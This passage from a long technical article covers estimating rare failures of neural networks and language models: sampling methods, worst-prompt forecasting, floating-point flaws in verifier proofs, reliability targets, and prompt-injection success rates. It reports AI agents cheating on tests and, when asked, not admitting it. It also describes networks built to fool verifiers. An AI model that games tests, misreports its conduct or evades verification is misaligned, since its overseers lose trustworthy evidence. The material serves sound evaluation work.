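| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, one token at a time | 225 | 707 | 83,800 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompts | 456 | 380 | 312,000 | 279,000 |
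| Activation extrapolation | 67 | 47 | 8 | 857 |
| Splitting on internal states | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling now comes last, the reverse of the 2024 result. Parulekar and Liu improved the results of activation extrapolation by fixing a bug in its published code. They also scored the raw estimates, which fully penalized importance sampling for the many rare tokens on which it found nothing and returned zero.

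The choice between the other two methods depends on α. Activation extrapolation tends to estimate too high, which is an advantage when low estimates are penalized heavily. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes estimates far too low. Neither is precise. At α = 1.5, a single estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 110 would have a loss of 17, although a few very bad estimates dominate these averages and the typical error is smaller. The true values also have some error. A rate of 10^−9 corresponds to only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion prompts, so its relative standard error is 48%.

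### Splitting without access to the model's internals

Activation steering and activation extrapolation both require access to the model's internal states. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead run splitting using only prompts and responses. Splitting relies on small random steps, and it isn't obvious what counts as a small step between prompts. Their tool, RareTrap, draws a random point in a 200-dimensional space and converts it into a 40-token string using the vocabulary of a small helper model. Moving the point slightly changes the prompt slightly.

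The main test used response length as the score and estimated how often a model's response reaches 20,000 tokens, a failure that wastes computing power. Estimates for ten open models given the same distribution of prompts ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Estimates for two commercial models were 1.3% for GPT-5.4 (from 1,900 prompts) and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort (from 3,700 prompts).

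A rare-event method was hardly necessary for GPT-5.4. At a failure rate of 1.3%, a plain sample of 1,900 prompts would contain about 25 failures, enough for a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.9%. Splitting helped more with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which a plain sample of 3,700 would have contained only about one failure.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They say they have not validated the method for much rarer failures.

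The results depend heavily on the helper model. Nemotron-Nano-9B reached the limit 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.93% of the time with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. RareTrap's prompts are also strings of tokens that few users would type. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the figures as reference measurements for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the failures occur in use.

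### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

An accurate failure probability for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling of 100 responses per prompt confirmed the general pattern, with Phi-4 giving a harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of their worst rewordings.

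A developer may have a few hundred test prompts, but users will send many more, and the developer needs to know how likely the worst of those is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts this from the test prompts with the highest failure probabilities.

Their method can be explained by writing each failure probability as 10^−e, so that a smaller exponent e means a more dangerous prompt. They assume that, among the most dangerous prompts, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the lowest exponent by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-highest failure probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. The tenth-highest is roughly what a tester would expect as the worst of 100 prompts. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the forecast continues this trend:

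| Number of prompts | Exponent e | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score of −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, which PT-LiRPA also uses, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line, and Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this type.

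The same line also forecasts the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to fail. For example, if each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

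To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each. They used token probabilities to calculate directly how likely several Claude models were to respond with one specific harmful sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared those forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of only the top ten.

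| Forecast | Average error | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

(The factors are converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale. The second row uses the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, because the probability of the full sentence was usually too small to cross a threshold.)

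For the worst prompt, the average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to 22 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 47, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

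The probability of one exact sentence is only a proxy for the risk that matters, since a model can give the same information in many different words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead checked for a key word anywhere in the response, using at least 100 sampled responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 17 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5. They correctly predicted whether that prompt would fail more than half the time in 75% of cases. Checking for a key word measures the risk more directly but requires about a million responses per substance. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could reduce that number.

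The researchers also varied the instructions a developer gives a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and forecast how often the model would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the share of instructions that led to such a choice were off by an average factor of 11, compared with over 12,000 for the baseline.

### What the forecasts assume about the prompts

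Test prompts and deployment prompts have to come from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because the researchers split one generated collection in two. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't cover cases where users change their behavior, as attackers do deliberately when they study which prompts fail and write better ones.

The forecast also requires the ten most dangerous test prompts to be extreme enough for the straight line to hold, and to be typical of prompts that are even more dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is of a different type, perhaps written in a language that the safety training neglected, and has a failure probability of 50%. A test set of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one. In the example above, the forecast for the worst failure probability among 100,000 prompts would be 1.7%, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of those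 prompts has a failure probability of 50%.

Forecasts also become less certain the further they extrapolate. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst prompt for deployments of at most 90,000 prompts, while a popular model may receive billions a day. They argue that reaching billions requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and their experiments covered at most about three.

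Angell and colleagues make a related prediction without extrapolating. If a share F of test prompts has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts reaches it is 1 − F^n. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula predicted the results for the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, and the test therefore shows that the formula works for new wordings of familiar requests. For any threshold above the highest failure probability measured, the estimate of F is 1, and the predicted chance is zero however many prompts users send.

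### Failures that the search never reaches

Splitting can also miss an entire type of failure. Suppose the one-input network from the first example also violates the property when x is between 0.2 and 0.2001, and scores at nearby values do not indicate this. The true violation rate is now about one in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that all 1,000 initial draws miss that interval. If they do, the tester discards everything below 0.9, the small random steps never lead back, and the estimate is still one in a million, about 100 times too low. A plain sample of 30,000 draws would have had a 95% chance of finding the second type of failure.

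Importance sampling has the same problem when the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures. Suppose the original model begins with a refusal and then helps anyway in one of every 1,000 responses. The altered model rarely refuses, so it writes such a response only once in a million. A tester who draws 500 responses from it will almost certainly see none of them. The estimate in the earlier example would stay at 0.01%, when the true rate is 0.11%. If one such response did appear, its weight would be 1,000, and the estimate would jump to about 200%. The method is correct on average only because these rare, impossibly high estimates offset the others, nearly all of which are too low.

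Repeating the calculation doesn't reliably expose such errors. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting on internal states five times for each of 264 target tokens. Repeated estimates for the same token typically agreed to within about 25%. The errors varied much more between tokens, with a standard deviation ranging from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and type of prompt. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the internal states, because its extremes did not match the real ones. Every run used that distribution and had the same error, so an error margin based on the spread between runs would have been far too narrow.

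A tester can partly guard against this by repeating the estimate with a different score or a different altered model, and by also running a plain sample and an attack. If a violation turns up that should be practically impossible according to the estimate, that is strong evidence that the method missed something. Agreement between the methods is reassuring, but they could all have missed the same type of failure.

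### Why a tiny estimate is weaker than a proven bound

A proven upper bound of one in a billion limits the combined probability of all violations, including those nobody has found. An estimate of one in a billion does not limit how far the true rate can lie above it, even when the method is correct on average. If the method also never gives negative estimates, its estimate can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of runs, so a tester who gets an estimate of one in a billion can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least one in 20 billion. Like the proven lower bounds on harmful responses in the previous section, these methods are better at showing that a risk exists than at showing that it is small.

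Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety. Webb and colleagues warn that their own method may be unsuitable when an attacker chooses the inputs.

The initial plain draws in a splitting run give an upper bound on the failure rate that doesn't depend on the score. Webb and colleagues began most of their runs with 10,000 draws. If none of these violates the property, the bound is 0.03% at 95% confidence. The final estimate may be one in a billion, but concluding that the rate is that far below 0.03% requires assuming that the score led the search to every important type of failure.

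## When a proof does not hold on the deployed system

A proven bound applies only to the network that the verifier analyzed. Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation to a limited number of digits, so its outputs differ slightly. A verifier can prove that R is 100% for the ideal network even though the deployed network violates the property.

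### How the order of a sum can change a label

Suppose a tissue classifier adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100 and labels the sample malignant if the total is above 0.5. The exact total is 0.8, so the correct label is "malignant". Now suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits.

- Adding from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. The second 0.4 disappears in the same way, and subtracting 100 leaves 0. The label is "benign".
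- Adding the two large numbers first, 100 − 100 is 0, and the other two numbers bring the total to 0.8. The label is "malignant".

Real computers also round numbers, but they keep more digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

Programmers rarely choose the order in which a program adds numbers. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. On some systems, the order can change from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations, also lists scheduling and merging several operations into one as causes of varying results.

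In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores so little that the label changes only where two categories are almost tied. This would hardly affect a region share of 87.5%, but a single violating input would make a claim of 100% false.

### Why careful rounding in the verifier is not enough

Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between the two. The deployed system's result may still lie outside these bounds. In the example, a verifier that starts with 100 − 100 never has to round, so both of its bounds are 0.8, but software that adds from left to right returns 0. Giving the verifier more digits would not help, because it would still calculate the exact total.

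Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds from interval arithmetic contain the deployed system's result if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations as the software. If the order is unknown or varies, there is no such guarantee. Always adding the largest numbers first doesn't solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

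### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Researchers had exploited rounding against verifiers before. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused numerical errors in the optimization software that some verifiers use. The same year, Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Szász and colleagues designed networks whose behavior depends on either the precision or the order of operations.

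Szász and colleagues started with a digit classifier that was 98.11% accurate and added a few units that compute a sum like the one above. The result of the sum depends on where the network is running. In some environments the added units don't affect the classifier, and in others they make it give wrong labels, which reduces its accuracy to 0.11%. They made two networks in which the result depends on precision and three in which it depends on the order of addition.

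The order-sensitive networks ran in eight deployment environments, which combined two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of hardware (an ordinary processor and a graphics processor) and two batch sizes (one image or ten at a time). Eight verifiers then checked the networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN ran in three configurations, so there were ten verifier configurations in total. Each configuration checked 100 images and passed only if it certified none of them as robust.

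| What the network reacts to | Environments where it gave wrong labels | Verifier configurations misled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 (32-bit or 64-bit) | 10 of 10 |
| Order, first version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, second version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, third version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers failed in 26 of the 40 tests, or 16 of 30 without the third order-sensitive network. That network behaved normally in all eight environments, so the ten failures on it are less worrying in practice. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still detect the problem, because testers can rarely list every order that a complex system might use. They attribute the four successes on the second version to luck, since none of the methods guarantees that its bounds cover every order.

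These networks were deliberately built as attacks, so 26 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often proofs fail for ordinary networks. The result matters most to a buyer who receives a network and a proof from a supplier they have no reason to trust. R could be 100% for the ideal network and close to zero for the deployed one.

### Wrong verdicts in verifier competitions

Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of ordinary programming errors. In VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, tools try to determine whether properties hold for particular networks and input regions. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The table shows results for the 3,373 questions in the main track of the latest competition, as reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

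| Tool | Correct answers | Answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 | 1 |

The other five tools had no wrong answers on record. One of them, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 correct answers. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

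These errors include false proofs, but also cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample (a specific input that violates the property). Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Errors also tend to cluster. A single set of questions about sentence classifiers accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. α,β-CROWN made its one error on SoundnessBench, a set of questions that α,β-CROWN's own team designed to expose unsound verifiers by hiding violations from standard attacks.

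The organizers can easily check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. In 2026 they did this in a fixed software environment and required the input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output fell short of violating the property by 0.0001 or less, the tool that reported the counterexample kept its points, but the organizers did not use that counterexample against tools that had answered "holds".

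A "holds" answer is much harder to check. The organizers generally count it as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some question sets, such as 100 networks built from logical formulas, have known answers, but Ladner and colleagues list scoring against known answers as an idea for future competitions.

A false proof can therefore go unnoticed. ACT got full credit for answering "holds" to all 200 questions about vision transformers, image classifiers that use the same basic architecture as language models. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. On questions about CIFAR-100 photographs, however, ACT proved 35 and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The transformer set excludes images for which a strong attack found a violation, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 answers may all be correct, but its score would be the same if dozens were wrong and no other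 tool had found a counterexample.

Rounding can greatly affect results, as the previous year's competition shows. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the main track twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of one in a million. The number of wrong answers rose from 62 under the exact rule to 495 with the tolerance.

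All 433 additional errors were "holds" answers, 382 from SobolBox and 51 from four verifiers. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and can answer "holds" if it finds no violation, so its "holds" answers are not proofs. Some of the 433 answers may be correct for the property as written, because a tolerance makes the property slightly harder to satisfy. The organizers dropped the tolerance rule in 2026 for this reason.

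### Making the proof cover rounding

One solution is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so a verifier can reproduce the deployed calculation exactly, as VerQ2 does for the Parkinson's networks. The order can still matter if the software caps a running total at the largest storable value. With a cap of 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. The verifier must therefore apply the cap at the same points as the software.

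For floating-point networks, a verifier can instead calculate how large the rounding error could be. For a sum of n numbers, in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values)

where u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006, in 32-bit arithmetic. If a unit adds 785 numbers whose absolute values total 50, the error is at most about 0.0023. Suppose the network's final scores are sums like this, and the verifier has proved that the correct category leads by at least 0.01 throughout the region. Rounding can reduce that lead by at most 0.0046, so the label cannot change. In a deeper network, the verifier also has to track how errors from earlier layers grow.

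This bound would expose the hidden sums in the misleading networks. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, it allows an error of about 4, which is larger than the exact answer of 1, so the verifier could not rule out a different result. But the bound assumes the worst possible rounding, so it may prevent the verifier from certifying a network that is safe.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for rounding in the network's and the certifier's calculations. It combines error bounds with a limit on how much the network's output can change for a given change in input. It supports the theory with proofs in Rocq, a proof checker. Its guarantee does not cover systems that depart from standard floating-point rules. The paper also cites work that translates a network into C so that existing program verifiers can analyze its rounding.

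A developer can also force the software to use the same order every time, then give that order to the verifier. *TAO* notes that making results reproducible takes considerable engineering work and slows the system down.

### Checking the proof with a separate program

A verifier can write out its proof for a second, simpler program to check. In the unit square example from the section on branch and bound, the property fails when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. The proof would list the small squares that the verifier found safe. The checker would confirm that they lie inside the unit square without overlapping, and that the largest values of x1 and x2 in each add up to at most 1.5. The checker does not have to decide where to split, which is the hard part, so it can be short enough for people to inspect closely.

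Checking proofs would catch a false one even if no other tool could find a counterexample. It has already exposed a bug in the solver that Yang and colleagues built for binarized networks. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

An independent check catches mistakes in the verifier, including the numerical errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited. It does not make a proof about real numbers apply to a network that rounds, unless the proof includes the deployed arithmetic or a bound on its errors. The checker also takes the property as written, so it does not catch a faulty oracle.

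### Sampling the deployed build

A tester can also run random inputs through the deployed build, meaning the exact software, settings and hardware that users will rely on. This tests steps that most proofs leave out, such as resizing an image before the network receives it. If the build misclassifies nearly everything, as the misleading networks do in some environments, the tester will see it within the first few labeled images.

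The test has to match real use closely. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the first order-sensitive network was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. A tester who used batches of ten to save time would approve a network that misclassifies almost every image submitted alone. If the order of operations can vary between runs, the tester also needs to run the same inputs repeatedly under realistic load.

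Sampling will usually miss the rare inputs whose label changes only because two categories are almost tied. An attack on the deployed build is more likely to find them.

Sampling does not extend a proof about the ideal network to the deployed build. Suppose a verifier has proved that R is 100% for the ideal network, and a tester finds that the deployed build gives the same label as the ideal network on 2,995 random inputs. By the zero-failure bound, the deployed build's violation rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. The tester could have reached the same conclusion without the proof by checking that the deployed build kept its label on those inputs. The proof adds information about the deployed build only if a bound on the rounding error holds throughout the region.

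## Deciding on deployment from a reported percentage

Whoever approves a system must compare its reported failure rate with the highest rate they can accept. Transport engineers made this comparison long before neural networks, and some of the rates they accept are too low for any test to confirm.

### Reliability targets in aviation

The most often quoted target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a critical system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They do not consider the target unreasonable, because an airliner has many such systems.

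In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a program against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). At that rate, the average time to the first failure is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

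The testing time depends on how often the program has to act. A flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs per mission, so to meet its reliability target it can fail on at most about three inputs in 10^15. A program that received only one input a month could be tested to the same target in about 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. Sampling can therefore support very strong claims about a system that rarely acts, such as an emergency shutdown system. AI services that handle millions of requests a day would need far more testing.

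Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs as programmers removed bugs. For one program, the trend would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person with no other information should believe after a period without failures. If the system has run for time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

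t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of another million. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the record of the development method, but that record is usually too short to help much. By the same kind of reasoning, after n successes in n projects, the next project has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, so even after ten successes the chance of failure is one in twelve.

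Engineers can also run several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. But if the versions fail on the same difficult inputs, the chance of a failure within one hour could be as high as 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

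The same problem arises when a company puts a safety filter behind a language model. If the model and the filter each miss 1% of harmful requests, the combination misses 0.01% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they miss the same requests, it misses 1%. The company should therefore test the two together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

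American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. This is the zero-failure bound from the first section, with miles in place of samples. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

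The required mileage depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die over that distance.

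In a December 2025 reply in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a participant questions the size of the fleet and calculates that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would reach 275 million miles in just over five months. But a fleet that large would mostly belong to ordinary customers, so the evidence would arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. A regulator could approve a small fleet first and allow more cars as the miles accumulate. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend regulations that can change as the technology develops.

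### What aviation guidance asks of machine learning

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published detailed guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA asks applicants to start with the safety objectives for the aircraft function and derive from them the performance the model needs. Applicants then measure the model's errors, add a margin for new data, and convert the result into a probability of failure. This probability goes into the safety assessment of the whole system, along with the effect of any later steps that catch the model's mistakes.

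The margin for new data is hard to calculate. One formula in the guidance limits how much worse the error rate on new data can be than the rate on the n training examples:

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how flexible the type of model is. If d is one million and there are ten million training examples, the limit is about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 120 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead, which amounts to a sampling estimate.

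An average error rate isn't enough for approval. The applicant also has to test the model with sensor noise across all its intended operating conditions, in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs outside its intended use, and on inputs designed to cause errors. EASA considers formal verification promising for this, but describes current methods as "limited to local evaluations". After approval, the operator has to record data that would show whether the original assumptions still hold.

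This guidance is still developing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications under the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 it released for comment a third version of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. EUROCAE, a standards body for aviation electronics, lists its standard for machine learning in aircraft as a draft due on December 31, 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the operator will detect changes in the data.

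### Attack success rates in release reports

Reports on new language models often include success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or code file. As with prompts and responses in the first section, the reported rate can be either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

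Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much an attack's success rate can depend on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

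The figure for 200 attempts can't be calculated from the figure for one. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would reach 79% after eight attempts and would succeed within 200 in practically every scenario. They apparently failed in about a fifth of scenarios, so the model must be much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. Taken alone, 200 independent failures would support an upper limit of 1.5% on the chance of success per attempt.

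Digital Applied (2026) gives a more recent figure from Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Attacks that adapt to the model's responses had a success rate of 0.41% in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this is a share of attempts, a buyer also needs to know how the successes were distributed across scenarios. With 40 scenarios, for example, there would be 8,000 attempts and about 33 successes, which could all have come from one scenario or been spread across as many as 33.

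Anthropic says in its summary that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. This ranking helps a buyer choose among the tested models, but a buyer who has set a maximum acceptable attack success rate needs the measured rate, its error margin and the number of scenarios tested.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

Suppose a benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios, with the same number of runs in each. Model X cheats in 0.8% of runs and model Y in 4.1%. Model X could have cheated 0.8% of the time in each of the 25 scenarios, or 20% of the time in one and never in the others. The whole difference between the models could come from one scenario in which model Y's rate was about 83 percentage points higher (3.3 × 25).

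If the testers ran each scenario 40 times, model X cheated in 8 of the 1,000 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.35% to 1.57%. But runs of one scenario tend to have similar outcomes. If their correlation is 0.2, the correction for related prompts in the first section makes the 1,000 runs equivalent to about 114 independent ones. Running the same scenarios more times adds very little, because 25 scenarios with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 125 independent runs.

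Repeated runs show how a model behaves in those 25 scenarios, but a buyer usually wants to know about others. Even if a model did not cheat in any of the 25, up to 11.3% of all scenarios could still provoke cheating, according to the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. The bound also assumes that the testers drew the 25 at random from the situations the buyer cares about, which is unlikely if they designed them to tempt models.

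Such a benchmark is still informative about large differences. For example, a model that cheated in half of all runs must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in its tests of hacking ability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, with 475 runs each. If the runs were independent, a five-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the institute ran each task five times, and runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.25, each model's 475 runs would give about as much information as 238 independent runs, and the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

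These rates also depend on the oracle. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A tester who relied on the models' own accounts would miss many cases.

### Two reports and a limit of 0.1%

Suppose a bank uses a small neural network to label ten million card payments a day as "legitimate" or "fraud". The robustness property is that a small random change to a payment's details, such as a few cents in the amount or a few minutes in the time, does not change the label. The bank will accept a violation rate of at most 0.1%.

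It receives two reports on the network. Report A is a sampling estimate, with no violations in 3,000 random cases. Report B comes from a verifier, which proved that the robust fraction is at least 99.2% and left the other 0.8% unresolved. Both use the same distribution of payments and changes.

Applied to Report A, the zero-failure bound gives a violation rate below 0.0999% at 95% confidence, so the network narrowly passes. At 99% confidence the limit would be 0.153%, and the tester would need 4,603 clean samples for the network to pass. The bank should therefore choose its confidence level before it sees the report.

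The test is also harsh on good networks:

| True violation rate | Chance of no violations in 3,000 samples |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 97% |

A network with half the permitted violation rate would fail the test almost four times out of five. To accept such networks more often, the bank would need a larger sample and a rule that allows some violations.

Report B places the violation rate between 0% and 0.8%, so we can't tell from it whether the network meets the limit. To show that it does, the verifier would have to prove that at least another 0.7 percentage points satisfy the property, which is seven-eighths of the unresolved share.

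Report A is stronger evidence about the overall violation rate than Report B, provided the tester really drew the cases at random. If the rate were above 0.8%, the chance of 3,000 clean samples would be less than one in 20 billion. Report B's advantage is that it identifies which cases are safe.

The bank can use this to combine verification with sampling. The overall violation rate is 0.8% times the rate within the unresolved part, so it is at most 0.1% if no more than 12.5% of the unresolved cases are violations. Showing this at 95% confidence takes only 23 samples from the unresolved part, provided none is a violation. The tester may have to draw about 2,900 cases to find them, but can discard those the verifier has already proved safe and test only the remaining 23. This saves a lot of work if a person has to judge each output, but little if testing a case only means running the network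 for a fraction of a millisecond.

### When the inputs in use are different

In December, the bank's customers make larger purchases at unusual times. Report B's proofs still hold, because how often a case occurs doesn't affect whether it satisfies the property. But the unresolved cases might grow from 0.8% of payments to 8%, which would raise the upper limit on the violation rate to 8%.

Report A includes no such list of safe cases. The bank can adjust the report's limit for December only if it can say how much the distribution has changed. If no case has become more than five times as likely, the violation rate can be at most five times as high, so the limit becomes 0.5%. If 2% of payments are of a new type that the sample couldn't have included, the limit is about 2.1%, since all the new payments might be violations. Proofs don't cover the new type either, unless it falls within the region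 that the verifier analyzed.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with ordinary software, whose reliability varies considerably from one user to another. They knew of no method for converting a result between environments. The practical solution is to keep sampling after deployment. If the bank tests 3,000 random payments every day, it gets a new estimate of the violation rate for that day's distribution. If the rate rose to 1%, the first sample after that would contain about 30 violations.

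### When an attacker can retry

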